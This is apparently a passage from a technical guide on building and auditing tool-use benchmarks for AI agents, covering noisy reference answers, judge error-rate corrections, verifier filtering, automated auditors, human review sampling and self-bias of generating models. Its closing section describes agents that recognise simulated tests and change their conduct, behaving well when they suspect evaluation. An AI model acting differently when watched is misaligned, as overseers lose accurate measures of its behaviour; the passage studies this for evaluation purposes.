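The formula for impossible items fits two real cases well. When Gurram scored runs against the original call sequences instead of the corrected ones, average accuracy fell from 46.8% to 27.5%. The formula gives 29% if every contradictory reference (38% of the total) made its item impossible. In WorkBench, GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57% after the corrections, which matches the formula if 14% of the original tasks were impossible. Styles and Miller estimate that their fixes affected about 14% of tasks, although models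 could already pass some of those tasks before the fixes.

Scoring rules rarely reject correct answers and accept incorrect ones at the same rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the general formula for the resulting score in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If an agent's true accuracy is *a*, and a scorer accepts a share *q*₁ of correct answers and rejects a share *q*₀ of incorrect ones, the expected score is *aq*₁ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*₀). Their example judge, with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7, overrates every agent whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates every agent above that. On average, an agent with a true accuracy of 30% would score 48%, and one with 95% would score 87%.

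The formula can also be solved for the true accuracy. If *p* is the observed score, then

*a* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

With both rates at 0.9, an observed 82% is corrected to (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 90%. The builder must estimate these rates from items with trustworthy labels, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected score. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting an interval narrower than ten points takes about 200 labelled items, however large the test is. The labels also have to be right, and the annotators in Gurram's study would have supplied consistent but misleading ones. The correction only adjusts the total, so the builder still doesn't know which verdicts are wrong.

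### Why noise matters most near the top

The same share of wrong labels matters more as agents improve, because it makes up more of their recorded failures. When an agent scores 98%, most of its recorded failures will come from errors in the test, so they are a poor guide to what the agent does badly.

WorkBench has reached this range. The best model completed 97.7% of the corrected tasks, and the fourth best completed 94.9%. That 2.8-point difference is about 19 tasks, fewer than the 56 whose wording or answer Styles and Miller had changed. Faulty tasks could easily have determined the order of the leading models on the original version.

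When models score highly on a test, builders often keep only the items that current models fail, but this raises the share of items with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measures this effect on 50,000 photographs whose original labels people had later rechecked. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among images where all 66 image classifiers disagreed with the original label. Good models consistently fail mislabelled items, which makes those items look difficult. These figures are for images, but the same selection would occur in a tool-use test. The builder should recheck the answers to the hardest items before publishing them as a separate set.

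### Noise that favours one agent

Random scoring errors make two agents look more alike, but errors that depend on the agent can reverse their order. Suppose one agent solves 90% of tasks and another solves 88%. If the scoring reverses 10% of verdicts on the first agent and 4% on the second, they appear to score 82% and 85%. A larger test only makes the wrong order look more certain. In tool use, the order can reverse when the reference path comes from a model that works the same way as one of the agents, so that the scoring rejects more of the other agent's valid solutions.

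Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which a model judge reversed the ranking of two models on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge put it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead. The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from Qwen 2.5. On the scale *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's.

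Correcting the scores with a single pair of error rates made the comparison worse, putting Gemma 3 behind by 33 points. Correction methods that used separate labels for each model did better, and one of them got the direction of the difference right but overstated the lead. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the scorer's error rates for each model before comparing the models. For a tool-use test, this means checking a random sample of passes and failures from every agent.

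An agent may also score higher because it has learned the wrong reference answers. Land and Bikel measured how often models agreed with labels that their method had flagged as mistakes. One reward model, a type of model trained to score answers, agreed with 78% of them, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them. Including a few items whose reference answers are known to be wrong, and leaving them out of the main score, can reveal such an agent.

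### Deriving the answer by running it

A builder can avoid many wrong references by producing a working solution before writing the request, which reverses the usual order. In *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2025) built StateGen, which does this for tasks in which a model writes a short program of API calls.

1. StateGen starts with random initial values. At each step, it lists the calls that are valid in the current state and chooses one, preferring combinations that it hasn't used yet.
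2. It continues until the program has five calls, and may add a branch that depends on a condition.
3. It runs the finished program and records the resulting state as the reference answer. If there is a branch, it changes the condition and runs the program again, so that the test covers both outcomes.
4. One GPT-4.1 agent describes the program as a request in ordinary language. Another checks that the description is clear and natural, and sends it back for up to three rounds.

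The reference answer can't contain a second random draw, because the request describes the program that produced the answer. The program also follows its own conditions. The scoring compares results instead of steps, so a model may reach the same state by a different route. Running the programs is essential, because when Huang, Song and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to write programs directly from the documentation, many needed repairs before they would run.

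This method makes errors less likely in the answer but more likely in the description. Three authors read all 180 pairs of programs and requests, and rejected 27 (15%) because the request was ambiguous, sounded unnatural, or mishandled the initial values. They then selected 40 pairs from each of three areas, giving 120 verified cases. GPT-4.1, the best of the five models they tested, solved 56%.

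One drawback of StateGen is that someone has to model each API by hand before it can combine the API's calls. For a speech service, a local stand-in replaced the remote calls, so those answers depend on how accurately the stand-in imitates the service. The requests also average 717 tokens, compared with 77 in a comparable part of BFCL. A request precise enough to determine one result reads more like a specification than something a customer would write.

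*ToolSpace* (2026) uses the same order for longer tasks, and its requests may not mention tool names or the order of calls. It keeps an item only if running the solution again passes every check on the final state, the intermediate states and the returned values. This removes items whose tools behave differently the second time, but the rerun doesn't involve the request, so a mistranslated task can still pass.

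People have to find those mistakes. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test with emotional customers, replayed its reference solutions and also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand. The review found 101 tasks that needed correction, or 17%, which is close to StateGen's rejection rate. A person also completed selected tasks that every model had failed, which is good evidence that those tasks were possible.

### Trying known attempts on the scoring rule

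A correct reference answer doesn't help if the scoring code applies it badly. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a task from τ²-Bench in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made all five expected calls and correctly answered $708, but it failed because the code searched its reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations. In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a person without returning anything. The agent still passed, because the scoring code checked for an unchanged database.

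A builder can find many such faults by scoring attempts whose correct verdict is already known. The first is the reference solution. *Veritas* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench's official solutions failed their own tests on 22 of 66 tasks, at least in that study's environment. The second is an agent that does nothing, which received full marks on 23 of τ²-Bench's airline and banking tasks. The third is a damaged solution, such as one with its last effective step removed. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions. Some of these may still have completed the task, so a person has to read each one before concluding that the test is faulty.

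The scoring rule should also stay the same from run to run. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one agent on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench 23 times, and its scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of this spread comes from the agent, and part comes from the default scorer, which has a model write new criteria for every task on every run. Writing the criteria once and saving them removes that second source of variation. Rescoring the same saved runs several times with those criteria then shows how much the judge's scores vary.

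Where possible, code should decide whether the task was completed, and a model should judge only matters such as tone. Vaghasiya and colleagues tested this arrangement with six models on 70 tasks of their own. The model judge could not overrule a failed check of the stored data. The verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases, and the other 19 were all cases that the experts passed and the arrangement failed. Because these tasks differ from those in the benchmarks the team audited, the result doesn't prove that the arrangement would fix those benchmarks.

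Items with injected errors also need a test of whether the error does any harm. The builder leaves the altered call in place, runs the remaining steps of the original solution and scores the result. If the run passes, either the error is harmless or the scoring rule doesn't check what the error damaged. In the email task, a pass would mean that the mail tool accepts both `body` and `content`, or that the scoring never checks the sent message. The builder then runs the reference repair from the same point, and this run should pass. Both runs need a tool that executes the calls, because a simulator may reject a valid one.

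## Reviewing and filtering the finished items

An item can be faulty even when each of its parts has passed its own check, because the parts may not fit together. Reviewing every item by hand is slow, so a builder should start with the checks that take the least time and effort, and have people review only what the other checks can't decide.

| Stage | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
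| Format and schema checks in code | Unreadable calls, unknown tools, wrong types, cut-off text, an "error" identical to the original call | Anything that depends on meaning |
| Re-execution | Reference solutions that no longer work, scoring that passes an idle agent, verdicts that change between runs | A working solution to a different task from the one requested |
| Verifier model | Requests that lost a condition, implausible errors, ambiguous wording | Faults the model doesn't recognise, often the same ones every time |
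| Runs by several agents | Valid solutions that the scoring rejects, impossible tasks, injected errors that never occur | Undeserved passes, if people read only the failures |
| Human review | Faults that need judgement, and the error rates of the earlier stages | Rare faults outside the sample |

### Code first

*ToolLoop* (2026), a method of generating tool-use data, shows why code should check items before a model does. Its verifier model agreed with manual labels 94% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned limits on parameters. In some, the verifier missed a fraction where the tool required a whole number. A schema check, which compares each call with the tool's declared parameters, always catches this error. It can't catch another error the verifier missed, which was a place name that isn't a city in a field meant for cities.

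Simple code can also reveal that a generator has stopped working. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a study of model judges for which a generator had to write wrong answers in Turkish. The generator had the same five-token output limit as the judges, so its answers broke off after about two words. As a result, one judge appeared to be 32 points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. It disappeared when a different model wrote the answers, which made it look like a real interaction between generator and judge.

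Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers. Of the answers, 81% began with cut-off filler such as "of course", 12% copied the correct answer, and the rest were fragments. With a separate limit for the generator, the judge chose correctly on all 80 items tested.

Counting the words in each answer or comparing the answers with the correct ones would have revealed the problem. In a follow-up test, Ballı's program was supposed to change one number in each of 50 sentences but skipped 20 without reporting it, and a comparison with the originals found all 20. The same comparison works for injected errors, because an altered call that is identical to the original contains no error. However, it shows only that something changed, and the change may be harmless.

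Next, the builder re-executes the known attempts (the reference solution, an idle agent and a damaged solution) on the finished item, in case a later edit broke something. If a model does the scoring, the builder should also score identical replies more than once. When *Veritas* did this on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark with a model judge, the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. On 47, the judge rejected a correct answer that was worded differently.

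### A pass rate is not a quality rate

Items that pass these checks go to a verifier model. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 items, 600 of them bad, and the verifier accepts 95% of the good items and 20% of the bad ones.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Passed | 380 | 120 | 500 |
| Rejected | 20 | 480 | 500 |

The verifier rejects four out of five bad items and passes 50% of all items, but 24% of the items it passes are bad. Tossing a coin for each item would give the same pass rate, but 60% of the passed items would be bad. A low pass rate, such as CriticTool's 18.63%, therefore doesn't show that a filter discarded the right items.

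In general, if a share *b* of the generated items is bad, and the verifier passes a share *g* of good items and *f* of bad ones, the bad share of the survivors is

*bf* / (*bf* + (1 − *b*)*g*).

The generator's quality matters as much as the filter's. If only 10% of the generated items had been bad, 2.3% of the items that passed the same verifier would have been bad.

A verifier that overlooks a missing condition once will often overlook it again, so a second pass removes fewer bad items than it would if the verifier's mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, a second pass would reduce the 120 bad survivors to 24, or about 6% of the remaining items. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) simulated repeated checks with artificial data. After five checks, reliability was 95.3%, compared with the 99.8% predicted by assuming independence. Faulty items that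 the verifier always accepts limit the reliability that repeated checks can reach. Money is usually better spent on a different kind of check, such as running the item.

### Measuring the verifier with broken items

To estimate *f* and *g*, the builder starts with items that people have checked and found sound, and breaks a copy of each in one known way. For the email task, one copy might lose the request to check for unread messages. Another might have the wrong recipient in its reference answer, and a third might have an injected call that works when it should fail. The verifier then judges the broken and intact items in mixed order, with nothing to show which are broken.

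If 20 of 100 broken items pass, the 95% interval for *f* is about 13 to 29%. In the example above, this means that 17 to 31% of the surviving items are bad. The builder should also report *f* for each kind of break, because a verifier may catch every missing condition but no harmless errors.

These two rates also make it possible to estimate how many of the generated items were bad. If the overall pass rate is *P*, then

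*b* = (*g* − *P*) / (*g* − *f*).

This is the correction Lee and colleagues apply to agents' scores, rearranged for a filter. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains how to estimate the rates from labelled examples, assuming those examples are independent of the items being tested.

Fiedler warns that a mismatch between the calibration items and the real ones distorts the estimate, and that the distortion grows as *g* − *f* shrinks. Suppose natural faults are subtler than the planted ones, so that items containing them pass 40% of the time instead of 20%. If half of all generated items passed, 82% of the generated items and 65% of those that passed would be bad. It is safer to add natural faults to the calibration set whenever reviewers find them.

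Measured rates differ widely between projects. *VisionFoundry* (2026) generated images with questions about them and checked 140 candidates by hand, including ones its verifier had rejected. The verifier had passed 99 of the 109 good items and one of the 31 bad ones. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, a clinician found factual errors in six of 60 synthetic items, and each of two model judges flagged only three of those six. Both samples of bad items are small, but a builder clearly can't take *f* from another project.

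The labels used for calibration also need checking. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, a verifier accepted 93% of the tool calls that a rule-based scorer marked correct, but 28% of all the calls it accepted were wrong according to the same scorer. The researchers then read 20 answers that the scorer had rejected and found that half were correct.

### Running agents and reading their failures

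Running a few agents from different developers several times each will expose faults that people missed when reading the items. The most useful runs to read are those on items that every agent fails, which may be impossible; items that even the weakest agent passes, which may be scored too loosely; and items where the verdict on the same agent changes between runs, which may have an unstable simulator or judge.

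Dong and colleagues read runs in this way for their computer-use audit and found that 15.3% of the recorded failures were caused by the test (95% interval 10.4 to 22.0%). In a further 3.3% of the runs, the saved record had too little information to decide.

Reviewers need a complete record. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model judge found 8 wrongly rejected solutions instead of 14, and another found 6 instead of 10. For an agent that calls tools, the equivalent evidence is the full text of each response and the state before and after each call. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes software that helps reviewers handle the volume of material. One such program, Docent, has helped researchers find unsolvable problems in benchmarks.

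Reviewers shouldn't remove an item just because every agent failed it, since that would also remove hard but valid items. They have to name a specific fault in the item. They should also check a sample of the items that agents passed by the same standard, because otherwise the review removes only the faults that lower scores.

### What automated auditors find

Several teams have had models look for faults in whole benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which gives a model four parts of a task: the instruction, the reference solution, the scoring script and the description of the environment. The model looks for contradictions among them and sorts these into 14 types. In one science task, the instruction named one data file and the reference solution read another.

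*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) followed in May and introduced Auto Benchmark Audit. Its auditor is an agent that can open files and run commands, and in a second mode it also reads records of earlier runs. To rate a fault, the auditor judges whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given only the prompt, could produce a solution that passes the tests.

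In November, *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) described the audit behind a new version of Terminal-Bench. The workflow combines public bug reports, task files and agent records, then runs the reference solution and proposes a repair for a maintainer to approve.

| Auditor | Categories of fault | Known faults found | Findings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard (best single model, 50 biology tasks) | Reference solution, scoring, instruction, environment | 13 of 24 | 39% exactly, 68% at least partly |
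| Auto Benchmark Audit (Terminal-Bench 2) | Instruction, environment, evaluation | 14 of 21 | 58% exactly, 71% at least partly |
| Terminal-Bench workflow | Mismatch between instruction and scoring, change after release, environment | 71% of repaired tasks | 57% |

The first two precision figures are probably too low, because a finding counted as right only if it matched a fault that somebody had already fixed. When people checked 56 of Auto Benchmark Audit's major findings directly, they judged 73% fully right and another 18% partly right. The Terminal-Bench figures are probably too high, because the team measured the workflow against repairs that the workflow had helped to choose. A fairer trial used 34 tasks from another collection, and people also reviewed every task. They confirmed 12 of the workflow's 14 flags but found faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer and scoring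 that varied at random.

Pooling the findings of several models catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. Five models together found 20 of the 24 known faults in BenchGuard's biology tasks. Requiring at least three of them to agree would have caught only 11. The five models produced 383 findings in total, and 272 of these matched no known fault. Tu and colleagues sorted through those 272 in under an hour and judged that 24 of them, concerning five tasks, were probably real. In one of those tasks, all five models reported that the reference solution silently dropped two samples, which the expert reviewers had missed.

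These audits are inexpensive. The five-model audit of 50 tasks cost $14.38, or about 29 cents a task. Auto Benchmark Audit costs around 60 cents a task with one stronger model, so 500 tasks cost roughly $200 to $400. The auditing models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so current models may find more problems.

Wang and colleagues audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged major faults in 25.7% of them overall and in 20.6% of those on agents and tool use. These figures are rough because some of the flags were false alarms. The audit also misses some problems. It flagged no major fault in the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, although Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the `refuel_data` tool in that domain bills customers for suspended lines. Reading a task's definition is a poor way to discover that a tool breaks its own rules, so contract checks on the tools are still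 necessary.

Some faults appear only after release. Although Terminal-Bench 2.0 had passed extensive review by people and models, Buchanan and colleagues had to repair 28 of its 89 tasks within months. In 43% of the repaired tasks, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a website. Inexpensive auditing models agreed poorly on which tasks had this fault, so the team detects it by rerunning the reference solution. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents changed by up to 12 points and their ranks by up to three places, although the overall order stayed much the same.

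An auditor's finding is best treated as unconfirmed until someone checks it, preferably by running the item. In the *Veritas* study, a model read the scoring code of 82 tasks and reported 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute each one. Running the code confirmed at least one fault in 27 of the tasks.

### How many items people should read

People should read items twice, for different purposes. The first reading comes before any agent runs and looks for a broken generator. If a share *p* of items is faulty, the number of items needed for a probability *C* of seeing at least one faulty item is

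*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item, a reviewer needs to check 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Ballı recommends 15 to 20 items for each combination of generating model, language and prompt. A builder of error tests should treat each error category as a separate combination, because one bad prompt can ruin a whole category without affecting the others.

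The second reading estimates how many faulty items remain after filtering, so it needs a random sample of the items that passed the filter. If a sample of 100 contains no faulty items, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about 3%, because a set with 3% faulty items would still produce such a sample about one time in 20. If five of the 100 are faulty, the 95% interval is about 2 to 11%. Showing that fewer than 1% are faulty takes a sample of about 300 with no faults.

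*ANCHOR* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that operate graphical interfaces, had annotators judge 100 runs sampled after filtering, without showing them the verifier's verdicts. They agreed with the verifier on 87 (95% confidence interval 79.0 to 92.2%). If all 100 had passed the filter, as the description suggests, annotators disputed about 13% of the runs the filter kept, though *ANCHOR* describes most of those cases as borderline. Estimating how many good items the filter rejected would require a second sample, drawn from the rejects.

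These intervals assume that faults are independent. Items cut from the same trajectory often share a fault, so it is better to sample trajectories and read one item from each. Rare categories need their own samples, because a random sample of 100 items will include only about five from a category that makes up 5% of the test. The builder then weights each category's fault rate by its share of the test.

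### Two reviewers and an adjudicator

At least two people should label each sampled item without seeing each other's labels, the verifier's verdict or any agent's score. They do need to see the tool outputs and the stored data, as Gurram's study showed. If they catch 70% of the faults planted in the sample, finding five natural faults in 100 items suggests that there are about seven.

Dong and colleagues' audit is a good example to follow, except that people did not label every run. Two language models from different developers labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then independently labelled all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed and 30 on which they had agreed. Where the two groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote settled their disagreements. The labels for the other 46 runs came from the models alone, so a fault that both models missed could have gone undetected.

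Evaluators should measure agreement before adjudication, while the labels are still independent. The two groups agreed on 85.6% of the 104 runs, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.59. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to one model to 20.2% according to one group of people. The set was deliberately full of hard cases, but a range that wide is worth publishing beside the final figure. Adjudicators also need an "unclear" label so they don't have to guess, and they should write down the reason for each decision. If the same kind of dispute keeps recurring, the instructions to reviewers are probably the cause.

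### Reporting what was rejected

A published test should state how many items entered each stage, how many failed and why. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which generates runs for training agents to grant access rights, gives such a breakdown for its model judge:

| Reason for rejection | Count |
|---|---|
| Incorrect or incomplete result | 895 |
| The agent never really used the skill | 431 |
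| Unnatural run | 385 |
| Access to a protected file | 129 |

A run can fail for several reasons, so the counts for each reason don't add up to the number of rejected runs. A second model also judged 100 unfiltered runs and agreed with the first on 91% of the decisions. This agreement rate measures how much the choice of judge matters, not how often either judge is right.

The builder can use the reasons for rejecting items to decide what to fix in the generator and to see whether the filter has changed the test. If the filter rejects long or unusual items more often than others, the remaining items will be easier than the original set, so the builder should compare the two sets on length, number of calls and error category. Keeping the rejected items lets others check whether the filter changed the test.

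A faulty item can sometimes be repaired instead of dropped, which preserves coverage. But Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs only loosened the scoring until the complaint no longer applied, so a repaired item should go back to the first stage.

### What simulated tools add to the review

The audits described above are weak evidence about tests with simulated tools. BenchGuard, the Terminal-Bench workflow and the computer-use audit examined tasks that run on real software. BenchGuard also excludes interactive tasks without deterministic checks, and agents that take irreversible actions such as sending email. Wang and colleagues required a verifiable answer for every task and give no separate results for tools that a model simulates.

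Reviews of model-written responses have been narrower. *SynthTools* used a judge to assess single responses, and *CriticTool*, by Huang and colleagues, used GPT-4o to check later changes to the items. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* used a judge model to rate 100 simulated runs, and the tool responses averaged 3.77 out of 5. That average doesn't show how many runs contained a false response.

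A builder can adapt the automated audits by treating the simulator as a fifth part of each task. The auditor then reads the simulator's prompt, settings and stored responses too, and looks for contradictions, such as a prompt that requires strict validation but also allows bad arguments. It should also compare the responses within each run, since a booking number has to stay the same between calls and a cancelled meeting has to stay cancelled.

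If the simulator's output varies, one successful run of the reference solution is not enough evidence that an item works. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Storing the simulator's responses and reusing them solves this for the calls in the reference solution, but an agent that takes another valid path may still receive an inconsistent response.

Somebody also has to compare a sample of the responses with the real tool or with records of it. If the model that wrote a response also decides whether it is right, the check is circular. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in EnvSimBench by running programs to get their labels. Even mismatches that look trivial can matter. When the SynthTools simulator disagreed with coded tools, the cause was mostly the order of checks, such as whether the tool verified the login before or after the parameters. That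 order may not matter in an ordinary task, but in a test of error handling it determines which error message the agent reads.

### Acceptance checklist

- Every call fits the tool's schema, and every injected error differs from the original call.
- The reference solution passes repeatedly, while an idle agent and a damaged solution fail.
- The injected error does harm if the agent ignores it, and the reference repair works.
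- The verifier's pass rates for good and broken items are known, with intervals, for each kind of fault.
- People have read 15 to 20 items from every generator prompt and error category.
- Several agents have run every item, and someone has read the unanimous failures and a sample of passes.
- Two people have independently labelled a random sample of the survivors, and the estimated fault rate has an interval.
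- Every simulated response is stored and labelled, and someone has compared a sample with the real tool.
- The published report gives the number of items rejected at each stage and the reasons.
- The test has a version number and a date for the next run of the reference solutions.

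## Bias from the simulating model, and tests that models recognise as artificial

Items can pass every acceptance check and still favour one agent, because they all share patterns from the model that helped write them. Agents may also behave differently once they recognise the tool responses as probably simulated. Reviewers who read items one at a time will rarely notice either problem, since both appear only when a builder compares whole sets of results.

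### How a test can favour the model that wrote it

GPT-4o came first of the fourteen models tested on CriticTool, a benchmark that it had helped to write, simulate and check. Experiments on other generated benchmarks suggest that this involvement may have given it an advantage, though it may simply have been the best model.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied benchmarks in which one model both writes the test inputs and scores the outputs, mainly for machine translation. Models favoured themselves in both jobs, and combining the jobs increased the bias. The bias was strong enough that every model ranked itself first, against the consensus of the others. The same tendency appeared in open-ended chat. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally do better on benchmarks they generated themselves, with an average self-bias of 0.103 on one task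 and 0.058 on another (higher values mean more bias).

The size of the effect in a tool-use test like CriticTool is unknown, because translation and chat are different tasks. The effect could arise there in several ways that need different remedies.

One source of this bias is familiar style. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues found that the texts each model generated resembled one another, even with controls for diversity, and that this similarity raised the model's own scores. Making the source texts more varied reduced the bias but didn't remove it. In tool use, an agent may more easily interpret error messages and requests phrased the way it would phrase them.

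Shared blind spots are harder to remove because they affect how models interpret an item. Suppose a generator writes a flight-booking task and its reference answer, taking "by Friday" to exclude Friday. A verifier from the same family may read the phrase the same way and pass the item. An agent from that family then gets credit for the misreading, while an agent that books a Friday flight fails. Rewording the item in another style would not correct the reference answer. Reviewers can look for such cases among the items that only agents from the generator's family pass.

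The generator also limits how hard the test can be. A model asked for believable mistakes can write only the kinds it is able to produce, and models of its generation may already be able to catch them. This may push all strong agents' scores towards the top, without necessarily favouring the generator, and faulty items then account for most of the remaining failures. *Silencer* also found that some models have a negative bias across generated benchmarks in general, not just on those from one generator. To detect a disadvantage that is common to all the generators, the builder needs some items written by people or taken from natural failures, because switching generators wouldn't reveal it.

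With injected errors, the bias might even work against the model that generated them. Models often overlook mistakes in their own output that they would correct in other text, so an agent could do worse on errors typical of its own family. A builder therefore shouldn't assume the direction of the bias and subtract a few points from the generator's score to correct for it.

### Rebuilding part of the test with another model

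The direct test is to rebuild a subset of the items with a simulator and error generator from a different developer, then run every agent on both versions. The rebuilt items should start from the same correct trajectories and have the same error categories at the same steps. They also need the same human review, or a difference in filtering could look like a difference between models.

The agents should include at least one from each generator's family and one from neither. These invented scores show why:

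| Agent | Items built by model A | Items built by model B |
|---|---|---|
| From A's family | 78% | 70% |
| From B's family | 72% | 74% |
| From neither | 66% | 62% |

The unrelated agent lost four points on B's items, which suggests that they are somewhat harder. That alone would be harmless, but A's relative lost eight points while B's relative gained two, which reversed their order. The family effect is the difference between those changes, (78 − 70) − (72 − 74), or ten points. If the builder had compared only the average scores, 72% and about 69%, the two versions would have looked nearly equivalent.

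Measuring this effect takes many items because it combines four scores, each with its own uncertainty. With 300 items in each version and independent results, the 95% margin of error on the ten-point effect would also be about ten points. Running both agents on the same items usually narrows the margin, but a subset of 50 items would be enough to detect only a very large bias.

The builder should also rebuild the subset with the original generator, to measure how much the scores change when the model stays the same. If two agents also swap places between the original generator's two versions, the cause is ordinary variation, not the other developer's model. If the order changes only with the new model, the builder can replace the simulator, the error generator and the verifier one at a time to find which is responsible.

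### Swapping the simulated user in AppWorld-UL

Published tests rarely include such a swap. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports one, but for a simulated user rather than a simulated tool. Its 516 tasks run on nine imitation apps written in ordinary code, and people made all the changes to the tasks by hand, so the simulated user is the main place where a language model could distort the test.

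In each task, the agent needs information that only the user has, such as which of two notes to attach to an email. The simulated user has a short list of questions and answers. If the agent's question matches one on the list, the simulated user gives the listed answer in its own words. Otherwise it deflects, for example with "Please decide it yourself". This gives the model simulating the user much less freedom than a prompt to play a customer.

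The team read 312 replies from runs with GPT-5.5 as the agent and found four that were wrong (1.3%, 95% interval about 0.5 to 3%). The sample covers only tasks with one kind of missing information and excludes the 210 harder tasks that combine two or three.

They then ran the same agent with three models simulating the user. A task counted as solved if the agent completed it and asked every necessary question.

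| Model that plays the user | Tasks solved | Scenarios with every version solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (the default) | 41.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5 | 44.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.2% | 22.1% |

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues describe the simulator as stable, citing a standard deviation of 2.2 points in the share of tasks solved. The range is more useful to someone comparing agents: GPT-5.5's score varied by 5.3 points, or about 27 tasks, depending on the simulated user. In the main results, which all used the default user, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6% of tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 41.8% and GLM 5.1 solved 38.9%. The 5.3-point range is larger than GPT-5.5's 2.9-point lead over GLM 5.1 but smaller than the 6.8 points by which it trailed Claude.

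Some or all of that range may be chance. Two runs of one agent on 516 tasks could differ by roughly six points even with the same simulated user, and the comparison includes no repeated runs to measure the actual variation. It also tested only one agent, so it can't show whether changing the simulated user changes how agents rank. If GPT-5 is simply a more helpful user, every agent might gain equally. The agent and all three simulated users were OpenAI models, so the experiment can't detect a preference for one developer's models. GPT-5.5 did not do best with itself as the user, which is mildly reassuring.

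The choice of simulating model can affect scores even when few replies are wrong. If the agent asks a vaguely worded question, one model may match it to a question on its list while another deflects, and a reviewer could accept both replies. When the simulated user deflects, the agent misses the information, and the scoring code also marks the question as never asked because it relies on the simulated user's own record of matched questions. A builder can separate the two effects by giving the same saved questions to each simulated user and comparing which ones it matches.

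### When an agent suspects a simulation

An agent that thinks a test is artificial may change its behaviour, which matters most when the test measures behaviour rather than skill. The best evidence comes from behavioural audits, which look for tendencies such as deception or sabotage. Many use Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, a model called the auditor writes the tool responses, as an API simulator does, but also invents the scenario and plays the user. A judge model then scores the transcript.

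*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), about one of Anthropic's models, distinguishes simulation awareness, where an agent thinks that the services aren't real, from evaluation awareness, where it thinks that someone is testing its conduct. Simulation awareness may lead the agent to take actions it would avoid if it thought the services were real, in which case the test overestimates its misconduct. Evaluation awareness may lead it to behave well, in which case the test underestimates its misconduct. In these audits, most of the models considered, in more than half of the samples, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. That count includes every transcript in which the model raised the possibility, so it is much broader than a count of transcripts in which the model reached a conclusion.

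Even a simple count of the remarks in which an agent suspects a test depends on how the audit works. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, point out that Petri's auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again, including after the agent has said that it is in a test. If the agent makes no such remark on the second attempt, it is unclear how to count the run. Researchers who publish a rate should state whether it covers all the attempts or only the last one.

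An agent can also recognise a test without saying so. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) therefore uses a judge model, which reads one audit transcript and one transcript from real use and decides which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. If the judge couldn't tell the two apart, the rate would be about 50%.

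Asking a model to rate a single transcript for realism worked less well, because the model sometimes confidently labelled real sessions as tests. Win rates, however, depend heavily on the real transcripts in the comparison. If those are all routine coding sessions, the judge can usually identify the test by choosing the more dramatic transcript.

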